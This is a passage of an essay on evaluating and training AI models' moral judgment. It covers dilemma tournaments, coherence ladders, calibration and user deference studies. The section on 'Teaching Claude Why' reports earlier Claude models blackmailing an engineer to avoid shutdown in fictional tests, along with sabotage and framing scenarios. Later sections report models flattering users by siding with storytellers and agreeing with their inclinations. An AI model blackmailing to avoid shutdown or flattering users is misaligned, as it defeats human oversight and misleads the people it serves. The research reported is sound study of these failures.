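The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A larger model summarised each dilemma as a situation and two duties, and a logic program checked that a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The program could confirm that the duties conflicted, but it couldn't make the moral judgment of which was more important.

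Training then ran as a tournament in which the model judged its own work:

1. The model received a dilemma and one of five moral theories, such as Kant's or utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers from that theory's point of view.
2. It compared every pair of answers for the quality of the argument. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders, so it made 56 comparisons.
3. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
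4. Answers that won more often earned more reward, minus a penalty for being longer than the other seven.
5. Training made answers like the winners more likely, and the updated model wrote and judged the next round.

The model judged arguments reasonably well when its preference didn't depend on the order in which they were presented. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters in 78.5% of those cases, compared with 80.4% for a much larger model. But the small model had no stable preference on about a third of the pairs, compared with about a tenth for the large one.

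De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the trained model on moral questions from outside the tournament.

| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options came in the other order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% |
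| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but no better at resisting flattery or a slanted question. It also used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "though" less often, and the reward favored words of obligation more strongly than any other feature of style the researchers measured. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use whatever premise is easiest to find, which is usually the one in the user's question. If they are right, a farmer who says his hens don't mind their cages would get a brisk, confident argument built on that claim.

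Two control experiments repeated the training with one change each. In one, training also adjusted the reasoning the model writes before its answer, which the main experiment had left alone. In the other, the dilemmas were synthetic instead of coming from novels. Both models were about as robust to reordering as the main one, and both sided with the storyteller more often, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. So neither the novels nor the untouched reasoning explains why greater consistency did not come with better judgment.

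In a third comparison, the researchers did no training and instead showed the original model four well-chosen examples before each question. Reordering then changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with both storytellers 26.8% of the time, both better results than the tournament produced. However, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, and it called 32 of 587 easy dilemmas unresolvable, up from 5. Stability under reordering is evidently easy to produce. It is also narrow, because the tournament made the model *more* sensitive to order when it was judging other people's arguments.

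Some of these tests are better evidence about moral judgment than others. Choosing the moral of a fable mostly requires understanding the story, so an error theorist could get full marks. The framing results depend heavily on which model does the scoring. The trained and untrained models each scored their own answers, and by this measure the untrained model accepted the user's framing 5.2% of the time. When a larger model scored the same answers, the figure was 54.3%, though both sets of scores showed that training made the problem worse. The quarrel test needs no judge and comes closest to testing moral judgment, and the tournament made almost no difference to its results.

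The researchers trained only one small model, and trained each version once. A larger model, or one with a separate judge, might do better. But a developer who looked only at the first two rows of the table would have thought the training was a success.

### Ladders of better and worse

Reordering tests whether a model is robust, but to test for coherence, researchers have to change something that matters and see whether the model responds sensibly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) did this with "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the last in a single respect. A ladder about hens, for example, might run from slightly roomier cages to a well-tended life outdoors.

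The researchers had one AI model write the ladders and kept 100 whose order another model could reliably reproduce. They then had 16 versions of various models choose between each rung and 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers roomier cages for hens to a new library for the town, it should also prefer an outdoor life for the hens to the library.

For each ladder and outside statement, this produces seven win rates, from p₁ for the bottom rung to p₇ for the top. The model passes if

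p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇,

so one dip anywhere is a failure. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 curves that pass, and a higher score is better. (Lazar's own overview has this backwards and describes the score as the proportion of violations.) GLM-4.5 Base, which had only learned to predict text, scored 10.1%. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top on 80.1%, and the average was 59.5%.

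When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one about 97% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which rung is better. Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped. It raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, above the largest model's score without reasoning. Size helped less, since the middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest both with and without reasoning.

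A flat curve also passes, so the scores need careful interpretation. A model that chose the hens every time, regardless of their living conditions, would score perfectly on that ladder. Claude's curves were unusually flat. A statistical test found a clear trend in only 58% of them, compared with 87% for GLM-4.5 Base. A flat curve isn't necessarily a fault, since someone might reasonably care more about any improvement for hens than about a library. But Ajayi and colleagues hope later work will use their framework to reward models for coherence, and a developer who rewarded this score alone might teach a model to ignore differences that matter.

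The 10.1% probably makes the base model look worse than it is. The researchers took its preferences from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, which show even tiny dips. For most of the other models, they used repeated choices, which could miss such dips. The base model did about as well as the best model on a more forgiving measure, which was how closely a steadily rising or falling curve fits the results.

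Queloz's argument does little to excuse the failures. Each ladder varies only one thing, and the statement on the other side stays the same. A pluralist may think that hens and libraries can't be compared on a common scale, so slightly better conditions for the hens needn't change the choice. That would justify a flat curve, but not choosing the hens when they live in cages and the library when they live outdoors.

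With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that models reproduce the contradictions in what people write about contested subjects. Lazar guesses instead that a model's values are coherent on subjects close to the material developers used to train its character, and revert to the base model's inconsistent values elsewhere. He hasn't tested this yet. If he is right, developers can't assume that a model will be sensible about religion because it is sensible about cruelty.

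### When the context changes

A changed answer is harder to interpret when people disagree about whether the change to the dilemma matters. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family or friends.

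Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that started out strict about rules shifted about as much as the others, so a developer can't assume that a model that answers the original dilemma firmly will stay firm.

People's judgments also shifted in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Putting family or friends in danger had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering at 10.5 and explicit benefits at 8.3. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift when people's judgments did. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the originals but tracked their response to vivid suffering better than most.

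Whether these shifts are mistakes depends on which moral theory is right. A utilitarian will say that a hostage's life matters equally whether or not she is your sister. Someone who thinks we owe more to the people close to us will say that a model should answer differently when she is. Either of them could be a realist or an expressivist.

If imagination can improve a moral opinion, as Blackburn thinks, a vivid description may correct a model's judgment rather than distort it, even though the outcomes stay the same. A model that condemns factory farms only after reading a detailed account of one may have been mistaken at first. Agreement with the survey wouldn't settle whether it was, since the people surveyed could be responding badly too.

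Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could make a model more or less sensitive to context by altering its internal activity. They suggest that a legal AI system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. A developer using this technique still needs a moral view to decide how sensitive the model should be.

### Teaching reasons along with conduct

Training on moral reasons seems to work better when the developer has already decided what conduct the reasons should support. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempt to correct a serious fault in earlier Claude models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios gave them a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests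 on average.

The researchers trained it on different sets of examples and measured the results. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

| Training examples | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| The model resists temptations like those in the tests (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The model resists them and explains its ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
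| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

In the last set, the *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and the model only gives advice. These examples look much less like the tests, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text that resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on examples close to the tests can improve test results without making a model much better in general, which makes it harder for a developer to notice what is still wrong.

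The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice about dilemmas to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. When they skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

The constitution partly served as an answer key. A good argument for either duty could win in the tournament, but no argument for blackmail could win in Anthropic's examples, however good it was. This may explain why reasons helped Claude and did so little for Gemma, though the two projects also differed in model size, training method and what they tested.

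A result like this doesn't show that a model has discovered why blackmail is wrong. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they ought to behave, then trained them further on examples. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Presumably a worse constitution would also have generalised, so a developer needs some reason to think hers is good. Realists and quasi-realists will look for that reason by thinking about morality. An error theorist can use the same training for his own purposes, because the tests measure whether a model blackmails people, not whether it believes a moral truth.

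Kutasov and colleagues also noticed that, after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" A developer who checks a model's values by asking about them should try both phrasings.

### Checks for a trained model

A developer can run the following checks without a complete answer key. Any failure is a reason to look more closely, but the theories differ on when a failure means the model has made a moral error.

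1. Put the options in a different order. Suppose the model says that eating meat is wrong when "wrong" comes first in the list and that it isn't when "wrong" comes second. Realists, quasi-realists and constructivists will say that one of these answers is mistaken. A subjectivist could say that the model's attitude changed and both answers were true, and Ayer would say that neither was true or false. If the model only had to pick between two equally good options, the change needn't be a moral error on any theory.

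2. Ask for the conclusion of an argument whose premises the model accepts, such as the earlier one about lying and your little brother. Denying the conclusion is an error on every theory that can explain moral reasoning, which excludes only early emotivism. It is a logical error, though, and doesn't reveal which of the model's claims is morally mistaken.

3. Tell the story of a quarrel from each side. If the model tells both narrators that they are right and the other person is wrong, realists and quasi-realists will call at least one answer a moral error. So will a cultural relativist, if the two people share a culture. A relativist who ties moral truth to each user's own standpoint can accept both answers.

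4. Include a false claim in the question, for example that hens can't feel pain. If the model repeats it, that is a factual error on every theory. Whether the model's moral conclusion is also wrong depends on how much the claim mattered. If the user slips in a moral claim instead, such as that animals don't matter, the developer needs her own moral judgment to say whether the model should have challenged it.

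5. Improve one option and leave the other alone. A model that then likes the improved option less is being incoherent, and anyone who agrees that the change was an improvement will think that the model has valued something wrongly. An error theorist will say only that its preferences are muddled, but that still makes it a bad adviser.

6. Replace a stranger with the user's brother. Whether a changed answer is an error depends on what we owe to our families. Realists disagree with one another about that, and so do expressivists, so metaethics won't settle it.

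7. Compare what the model says with what it does. If it condemns blackmail and then blackmails someone, its condemnation could still be true, though expressivists will doubt that it was ever against blackmail. Almost everyone except an error theorist will say that it acted wrongly.

8. Ask about cases that aren't in serious dispute. If the model says that torturing a child for fun is permissible, realists, quasi-realists and constructivists will call this a moral error, and relativists will too for nearly any standpoint a user might have. Many error theorists will mark the statement false too, but they would say the same of "torture is wrong". The developer can't leave this check out, because a model with cruel but well-ordered values could pass the first three.

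## Deciding when a model should state a moral view and when it should hedge

A model that passes all of these checks can still mislead people by sounding too sure of its moral views, or not sure enough. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, the model can say yes or no, or it can hedge in one of four ways:

- **Stating doubt:** "Eating meat is probably wrong, but I'm not certain."
- **Reporting disagreement:** "Thoughtful people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong."
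- **Attributing the claim to a standpoint:** "By Jain standards, eating meat is wrong."
- **Declining:** "I'd rather not give an opinion on that."

All four sound careful, but they tell the user different things, and which of them is accurate depends partly on metaethics.

### What each hedge tells the user

Someone who says that eating meat is *probably* wrong implies that there is something to be correct or mistaken about. Realists, constructivists and quasi-realists can accept that. An error theorist can't, because she is fairly sure that nothing is wrong, and "probably wrong" misrepresents her view almost as badly as "wrong" does. Ayer would say that a speaker can have mixed feelings about eating meat but can't be unsure whether "eating meat is wrong" is true. A relativist can be unsure what a community's standards imply about meat, but if he says "probably wrong", listeners may think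 he is unsure about a fact that holds for everyone.

A report that people disagree about a moral question can be accurate on every metaethical theory, since a survey can confirm it, but it can still mislead through what it suggests. A user who hears only that people disagree about eating meat may conclude that there is no right answer, which realists and quasi-realists deny. A relativist might worry instead that "disagree" suggests a Jain and a rancher can't both be right. The hedge is more misleading for torture. "Some philosophers deny that torturing a child for fun is wrong" is true, because error theorists deny it, but almost anyone who heard it would imagine philosophers who approve of torture.

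For a relativist, a moral claim is complete only if it says whose standpoint it is made from. Everyone else will regard a claim worded that way as a true report that doesn't answer the user's question, which is why error theorists may like it. But "by most people's standards, torturing a child for fun is wrong" sounds as if the speaker has reservations.

A model that declines to answer a moral question says nothing false, whichever moral theory is correct. But its refusal suggests different things depending on the question. A model that won't say whether eating meat is wrong resembles a teacher who keeps her politics out of the classroom, while refusing to say whether torturing children is wrong suggests that the question is open.

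### Why nobody can score moral confidence

For factual claims, a developer can check whether a model expresses the right amount of doubt by measuring its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true.

The usual measure of a set of probabilities is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each claim, it is

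(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is the average over many claims, and lower is better. Suppose a model says on ten different days that there is a 70% chance of rain, and it rains on seven of them. The model scores 0.09 on each wet day and 0.49 on each dry day, for an average of 0.21. If it had said 50% every day, it would have scored 0.25, and if it had said 99%, about 0.29.

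The score also rewards honesty. If a model's credence, or degree of belief, is q and it reports p, it should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

A model can assign a probability p to "eating meat is wrong", but nobody can supply the outcome o, because no event will settle the question the way rain settles a bet on the weather. If everyone condemned eating meat in 2200, a realist would say that they might all be mistaken, and a quasi-realist would want to know whether they had come to that view in a way she admired. A cultural relativist, by contrast, could in principle determine o by finding out what a culture's standards imply. An error theorist can set o = 0 for every claim that something is wrong, but the scores would be as uninformative as her answer key for a benchmark.

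A developer could use people's labels in place of o, but training on them would make the model most confident where labellers agree, including where they share a prejudice.

A developer can catch one kind of error without labels. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "eating meat is wrong" and 0.5 to "eating meat is not wrong". If eating meat is wrong, its two Brier scores add up to 0.34, and if it isn't, they add up to 0.74. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower and therefore better in both cases. So the developer can tell that the first pair is faulty without knowing whether eating meat is wrong. However, 0.99 and 0.01 would also pass this test. She could train a model to be well calibrated about facts and hope that it becomes well calibrated about morality too, but she would have no way to find out whether it had.

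### Whether doubts about morality should make a model hedge about torture

A model might doubt a moral claim because it is unsure about the particular case or because it suspects that nothing is right or wrong at all. Suppose it gives a 20% credence to error theory. If error theory is false, the model is 99% sure that torturing a child for fun is wrong and 70% sure that eating meat is wrong. Its overall credences are then

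- torture: 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, or about 79%
- meat: 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, or 56%.

The rest of its credence divides as follows:

| | It is wrong | It isn't wrong, though other things are | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a child for fun | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Eating meat | 56% | 24% | 20% |

A forecaster who is 79% sure of rain would say it will probably rain. By the same standard, the model should say that torturing a child for fun is probably wrong. Someone who takes both truthfulness and error theory seriously might accept this conclusion, but there are several ways to resist it.

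One is to say that "probably wrong" answers a different question from the one the user asked. Most people who ask whether something is wrong want to know how it compares with things that are fine. On that question, the model's odds of wrongness are 99 to 1 for torture and 7 to 3 for eating meat, whatever credence it gives to error theory. "Torture is probably wrong" would suggest that torture may well be defensible, a possibility to which the model assigns less than 1%. A historian who thinks there is a slight chance that the past is an illusion still doesn't write that the Battle of Hastings *probably* took place in 1066. But 20% is more than a slight chance, and a historian with that much doubt might owe her readers a preface explaining it. A model could similarly explain its general doubts about morality when a user asks about them, instead of attaching them to each moral claim.

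Another reply is to run the calculation backwards. If error theory is true, torture isn't wrong, so anyone who is 99% sure, all things considered, that torture is wrong can give error theory a credence of at most 1%. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world in a similar way when he held up his hands and said he was surer of them than of any premise in the sceptics' arguments. An error theorist will object that people would feel just as sure about torture if there were no moral facts. The calculation doesn't show which credence to revise, and for a language model both may be products of training. Its 20% credence in error theory might reflect little more than how often philosophers write about Mackie. Only 5% of the philosophers who answered PhilPapers' question accepted or leaned toward error theory. If the model used 5% as its credence, it would be 94% sure about torture and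 66.5% sure about meat.

The developer could also use the sentence from Hamer's distinction, "nothing justifies torturing a child for fun". Error theorists accept it too, so the model's 20% credence in error theory counts towards it, giving 79.2% + 20% = 99.2%. This works badly for meat, because the model's credence in "nothing justifies eating meat" would be 56% + 20% = 76%. Doubt about morality as a whole would make the model sound more confident that eating meat is indefensible.

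A model can sometimes give clear advice even when it is unsure about a moral claim. Hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to skip meat at dinner. So if a user mainly wants to avoid doing wrong and has other food she likes as much, the model can tell her that the vegetarian option is morally safer, whether it thinks the probability that eating meat is wrong is 56% or 26%.

### The rule for questions that evaluators can't settle

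On questions that evaluators don't know how to settle, Evans and colleagues would count overconfident statements as negligent and allow any sufficiently unconfident statement. For example, a system could say that high minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently, but it could not say flatly that they don't reduce employment.

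Evaluators treat a question as settled if nearly everyone who investigates it thoroughly reaches the same answer. By that test, "torturing a child for fun is wrong" is about as settled as a claim can be, and a model may state it without a caveat. Error theorists have investigated it and disagree, but there are few of them. "Eating meat is wrong" is unsettled, so evaluators would fault a model for flatly asserting or denying it. The model could say, "It seems to me that eating meat is usually wrong, because of what farm animals suffer, but many people who have thought hard about it disagree."

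A model should not tell a user that eating meat is 56% likely to be wrong, though the credences in the calculation may be useful to a developer. Evans and colleagues distinguish probabilistic statements from unconfident ones, giving the example of a system that announces, after considering all the evidence, that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. Such a precise figure suggests that the listener has little reason to look elsewhere, while an unconfident statement encourages her to consult other sources.

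The rule also allows a model to contradict a consensus if it does so tentatively. Evans and colleagues would let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees, because people need dissenting views to discover that a consensus is mistaken. In a society that accepted slavery, a model could have said that slavery seemed wrong to it, though most people there disagreed. But the rule would also allow "torturing a child for fun seems fine to me, though nearly everyone disagrees", because that sentence is tentative and reports the consensus correctly. The rule penalises only overconfidence, so a developer who wants to forbid that sentence needs another rule, about harm or decency.

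Evans and colleagues worry that developers would protect themselves by adding caveats to every statement, until users ignored the caveats as they ignore terms of service. They expect users to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly, partly because an occasional caveat shows which statements are unusually uncertain. This is another reason not to attach a caveat about error theory to every moral claim. If a model hedged about torture and eating meat in the same words, users couldn't tell that it was much surer about torture.

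### Whether users should take a model's word for it

Even if a model's view about eating meat were correct and well justified, a developer might not want users to adopt it just because the model stated it. Philosophers call this kind of reliance moral deference, and many find it objectionable between people. In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie, who knows a lot about the ethics of vegetarianism, for her position but not her arguments. Maggie says that eating meat is wrong, and Melanie adopts that belief. If Melanie already knew all the relevant non-moral facts that Maggie knew, her new belief seems odd, though it wouldn't be odd to take a geographer's word about a river.

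*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains a puzzle that Sarah McGrath raises for moral realists. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on those people should be as sensible as relying on any other expert. Yet deferring to someone else's moral judgment often seems odd. An expressivist can say this is because the person who defers is expressing an attitude she doesn't have.

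Realists can answer that we want more from people than correct moral beliefs. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations of what might be wrong with moral deference, including that it damages our character and that we should aim for moral understanding instead. Someone with moral understanding grasps why eating meat is wrong, if it is, and can work out what this implies about leather or fishing. Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*). According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that an action based on deference can't be morally worthy. If Melanie gives up meat only because Maggie said eating it is wrong, the animals' suffering isn't her reason.

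Enoch disagrees, arguing in *Moral Deference* that we must minimise our risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and so are sometimes obliged to defer. Suppose Melanie answers 70% of moral questions of some kind correctly and Maggie answers 90% correctly. If Melanie relies on her own judgment instead of Maggie's, her risk of being wrong triples from 10% to 30%. Enoch thinks deference still seems suspicious because the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment are about the particular thing that is wrong, such as an animal's pain, rather than wrongness in the abstract.

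The two sides on moral deference disagree less than they appear to. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* allows that deferring might almost always be worth it to avoid acting wrongly, but that learning the same truth without deferring would still have been better. The 2013 blog post *testimony and moral understanding* accepts that deference gives us knowledge without understanding, but denies that we would understand any more by ignoring reliable advice.

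Enoch's argument has a gap when applied to a language model. It requires Melanie to know that her adviser is more reliable than she is. We can check a weather model's Brier scores, but no model has a comparable record on disputed moral questions. Until someone finds another way to establish a model's reliability, a user has little reason to defer to it about whether eating meat is wrong. She doesn't need to defer to anyone about whether torturing children is wrong. The lack of a record counts against giving her a bare verdict about meat, but not against telling her what farm animals experience and which arguments people find persuasive, which she needs to reach her own understanding.

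### Many moral views and one adviser

Developers also have a political reason to be careful. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats moral disagreement as a problem of both justification and legitimacy. One of its examples is MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give medical ethics advice from an expert's verdicts on training cases. The program needed a single verdict for each case, so it couldn't learn from two experts who disagreed. At best, it could reproduce its trainer's judgment. Patients might reasonably ask why that person's ethics should govern their treatment, even if the trainer was right. Moral realists can take this question as seriously as anyone, since the existence of a moral truth doesn't give a company the authority to enforce its own opinion of it.

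A developer might therefore want a model to report disagreement fairly, but that is difficult. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment in which several models rated the strength of short policy arguments attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about AI and national security an average rating of 0.64 when it was credited to the College Republicans and 0.36 when the same text was credited to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For a civil-rights argument, the two ratings were almost equal. Loi thinks one plausible explanation is that models mark an argument down when it doesn't fit what they expect of its source. A model could slant a survey of views on eating meat in this way by underrating an argument for vegetarianism because it came from a farmer.

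Loi allows models to consider the source of an argument, because a farmer who argues against his own interest may deserve extra attention. He favors open rules that nobody taking part in a shared inquiry could reasonably reject, and opposes building in one privileged standpoint.

A model's mistakes are more serious when many people consult it. If a million people each consult a different adviser who is right 70% of the time, about 300,000 of them get a wrong answer, and most of those can hear a better one from a neighbor. If they all consult one equally accurate model, there is a 30% chance that the whole million get the same wrong answer. How much this matters depends on whether people believe what the model tells them.

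### How people rate AI moral advice

People tend to think well of AI moral advice when they don't know where it came from. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated unlabeled moral evaluations from people and from GPT-4, and gave GPT-4's higher ratings. The human evaluations came from undergraduates, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's style. Scientific American describes a harder test, in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*.

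Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from the same column to measure the effect of knowing the source. They divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favoring the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Appiah's advice and GPT-4's, with labels | 46.8% |
| The same advice without labels | 53.7% |

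The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may not be due entirely to the quality of the advice, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question, and comparing them suggests that the label lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points.

In four dilemmas, people favored GPT-4 less after seeing its advice. Appiah had said clearly what to do in these cases, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. The finding is exploratory and rests on few dilemmas, but it suggests that users may not appreciate a model that hedges.

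### Whether people follow the advice

High ratings of AI moral advice don't show that people defer to it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied deference in three experiments about everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have promised to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 and then find you could get $300 online.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some were told it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Compared with unselfish advice, selfish advice moved people's answers roughly 13 points toward the selfish option on a 100-point scale. People trusted the philosopher more but followed both advisers equally.

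In the second, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with other problems. The researchers had set it up to give half of them useless answers, such as suggesting potted plants and interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people thought much less of the chatbot, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as it did the others.

The third experiment tested whether reasons matter. All 663 participants received a selfish recommendation, accompanied by sensible reasons, absurd reasons (such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated), or a neutral restatement of the dilemma in place of reasons. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward selfishness, and adding sensible reasons did not significantly change that effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues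 conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five.

Reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which tested 165 people in Russia on 18 dilemmas. In 12 of the dilemmas, participants heard answers that most people there would reject. The answers came either from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call or from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with an AI that gave brief reasons, and 1.56 with an AI that gave none. Perhaps people accept a plausible recommendation without reasons but want reasons before they accept one that seems wrong to them. If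 so, a model's reasons would have the most influence in the cases where people ought to be suspicious.

People may also act differently from how they say they would. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a real chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers. Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ statistically significantly: £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none.

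GPT-5.5 had little chance to change anyone's mind, because it mostly agreed with people. In 87% of conversations, it endorsed what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When asked directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37.

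This complicates an attractive compromise, in which the model asks what the user thinks before it answers. The question would encourage her to form her own view, but the model might then simply agree with it. A developer can reduce that risk by having the model settle on its answer before it asks.

### How long the influence lasts

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules, and by slightly more in how much they relied on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations.

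In a second experiment with 274 people, those who had talked to the rule-based model relied more on moral rules, and this was associated with less support for policies the model hadn't discussed, as varied as compulsory organ donation and freer access to abortion. Developers who worry about influence therefore can't rely on having the model avoid a list of controversial topics.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change people's views of how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that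 had talked to them about something else, so they may not have noticed its influence. The study had only 53 participants, and just 26 of them contributed to the result about strictness.

Both studies used models instructed to take a side, so they show what a developer could do rather than what an ordinary chatbot does. None of these experiments compared the four hedges, but a researcher could do so by repeating the third experiment by Landes and colleagues with one version of the recommendation for each hedge. If people followed "this is probably fine" as readily as "this is fine", stating doubt would make the model's claims more accurate without making users more independent.

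### Recommended answers

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has to choose between hedges mainly by their meaning. In the table, a hypothetical model leans toward thinking eating meat is wrong, and a user has asked for its opinion.

| Position | "Is torturing a child for fun wrong?" | "Is eating meat wrong?" | Hedge most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | "Yes." | "I think so, because of the animals' suffering, but I may be mistaken." | Reporting disagreement about meat as if there were no right answer |
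| Constructivist | "Yes." | The realist's answer, with the doubt being about what careful reasoners would conclude | Attributing the claim to a community, when careful reasoners might reject its standards |
| Quasi-realist | "Yes." | The realist's answer | The same as for the realist |
| Relativist | "Yes, by your standards and nearly everyone else's." | "By Jain standards, yes. By many ranchers' standards, no." | Stating doubt, if it suggests a single answer for everyone |
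| Emotivist, such as Ayer | "Yes", as an expression of disapproval | "I'm against it, though I have mixed feelings." | Giving a probability that it is wrong |
| Error theorist | "Nothing justifies it." | A description of what happens to the animals and what people think about it | Saying that it is "probably wrong" |
| Developer unsure which theory is right | "Yes." | The main reasons on each side, then a tentative view | Declining to answer about torture, or giving an exact percentage for meat |

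## What AI companies instruct their models to say about moral questions

Some AI companies have published the instructions they want their models to follow, including when to state a moral view and when to hedge. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, contains rules, reasons for them, and short sample conversations with notes on which replies comply. The samples show how the rules apply to particular moral questions.

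### Which moral questions OpenAI treats as settled

OpenAI separated two kinds of moral question before it wrote the Model Spec. According to Fortune (2023), the company's early guidelines for ChatGPT had a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights. The guidelines allowed the model to write an argument for using more fossil fuels, but treated genocide and terrorist attacks differently.

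The first draft of the Model Spec followed in May 2024. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the spec's default behaviors, which include assuming an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind. A response published with the post on the forum LessWrong called this approach well-intentioned but crude, and proposed making models acutely aware of the distinction between facts and values.

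Training a model to sort every sentence into facts or values takes a side in metaethics. A realist thinks it is a fact that slavery is wrong, but the model would presumably put "slavery is wrong" among the values, and some users would conclude that it isn't really true.

In February 2025 OpenAI published a new version with a section called "Seek the truth together", which it presented in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* as part of a commitment to intellectual freedom. In the October 2025 version of that section, OpenAI gives the model different instructions for different questions:

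- **Factual questions**, such as whether the Earth is flat: rely on the evidence.
- **Matters of taste**, such as anchovy ice cream: chat, and respect the user's preference.
- **Moral questions**, such as whether euthanasia should be legal: describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance".
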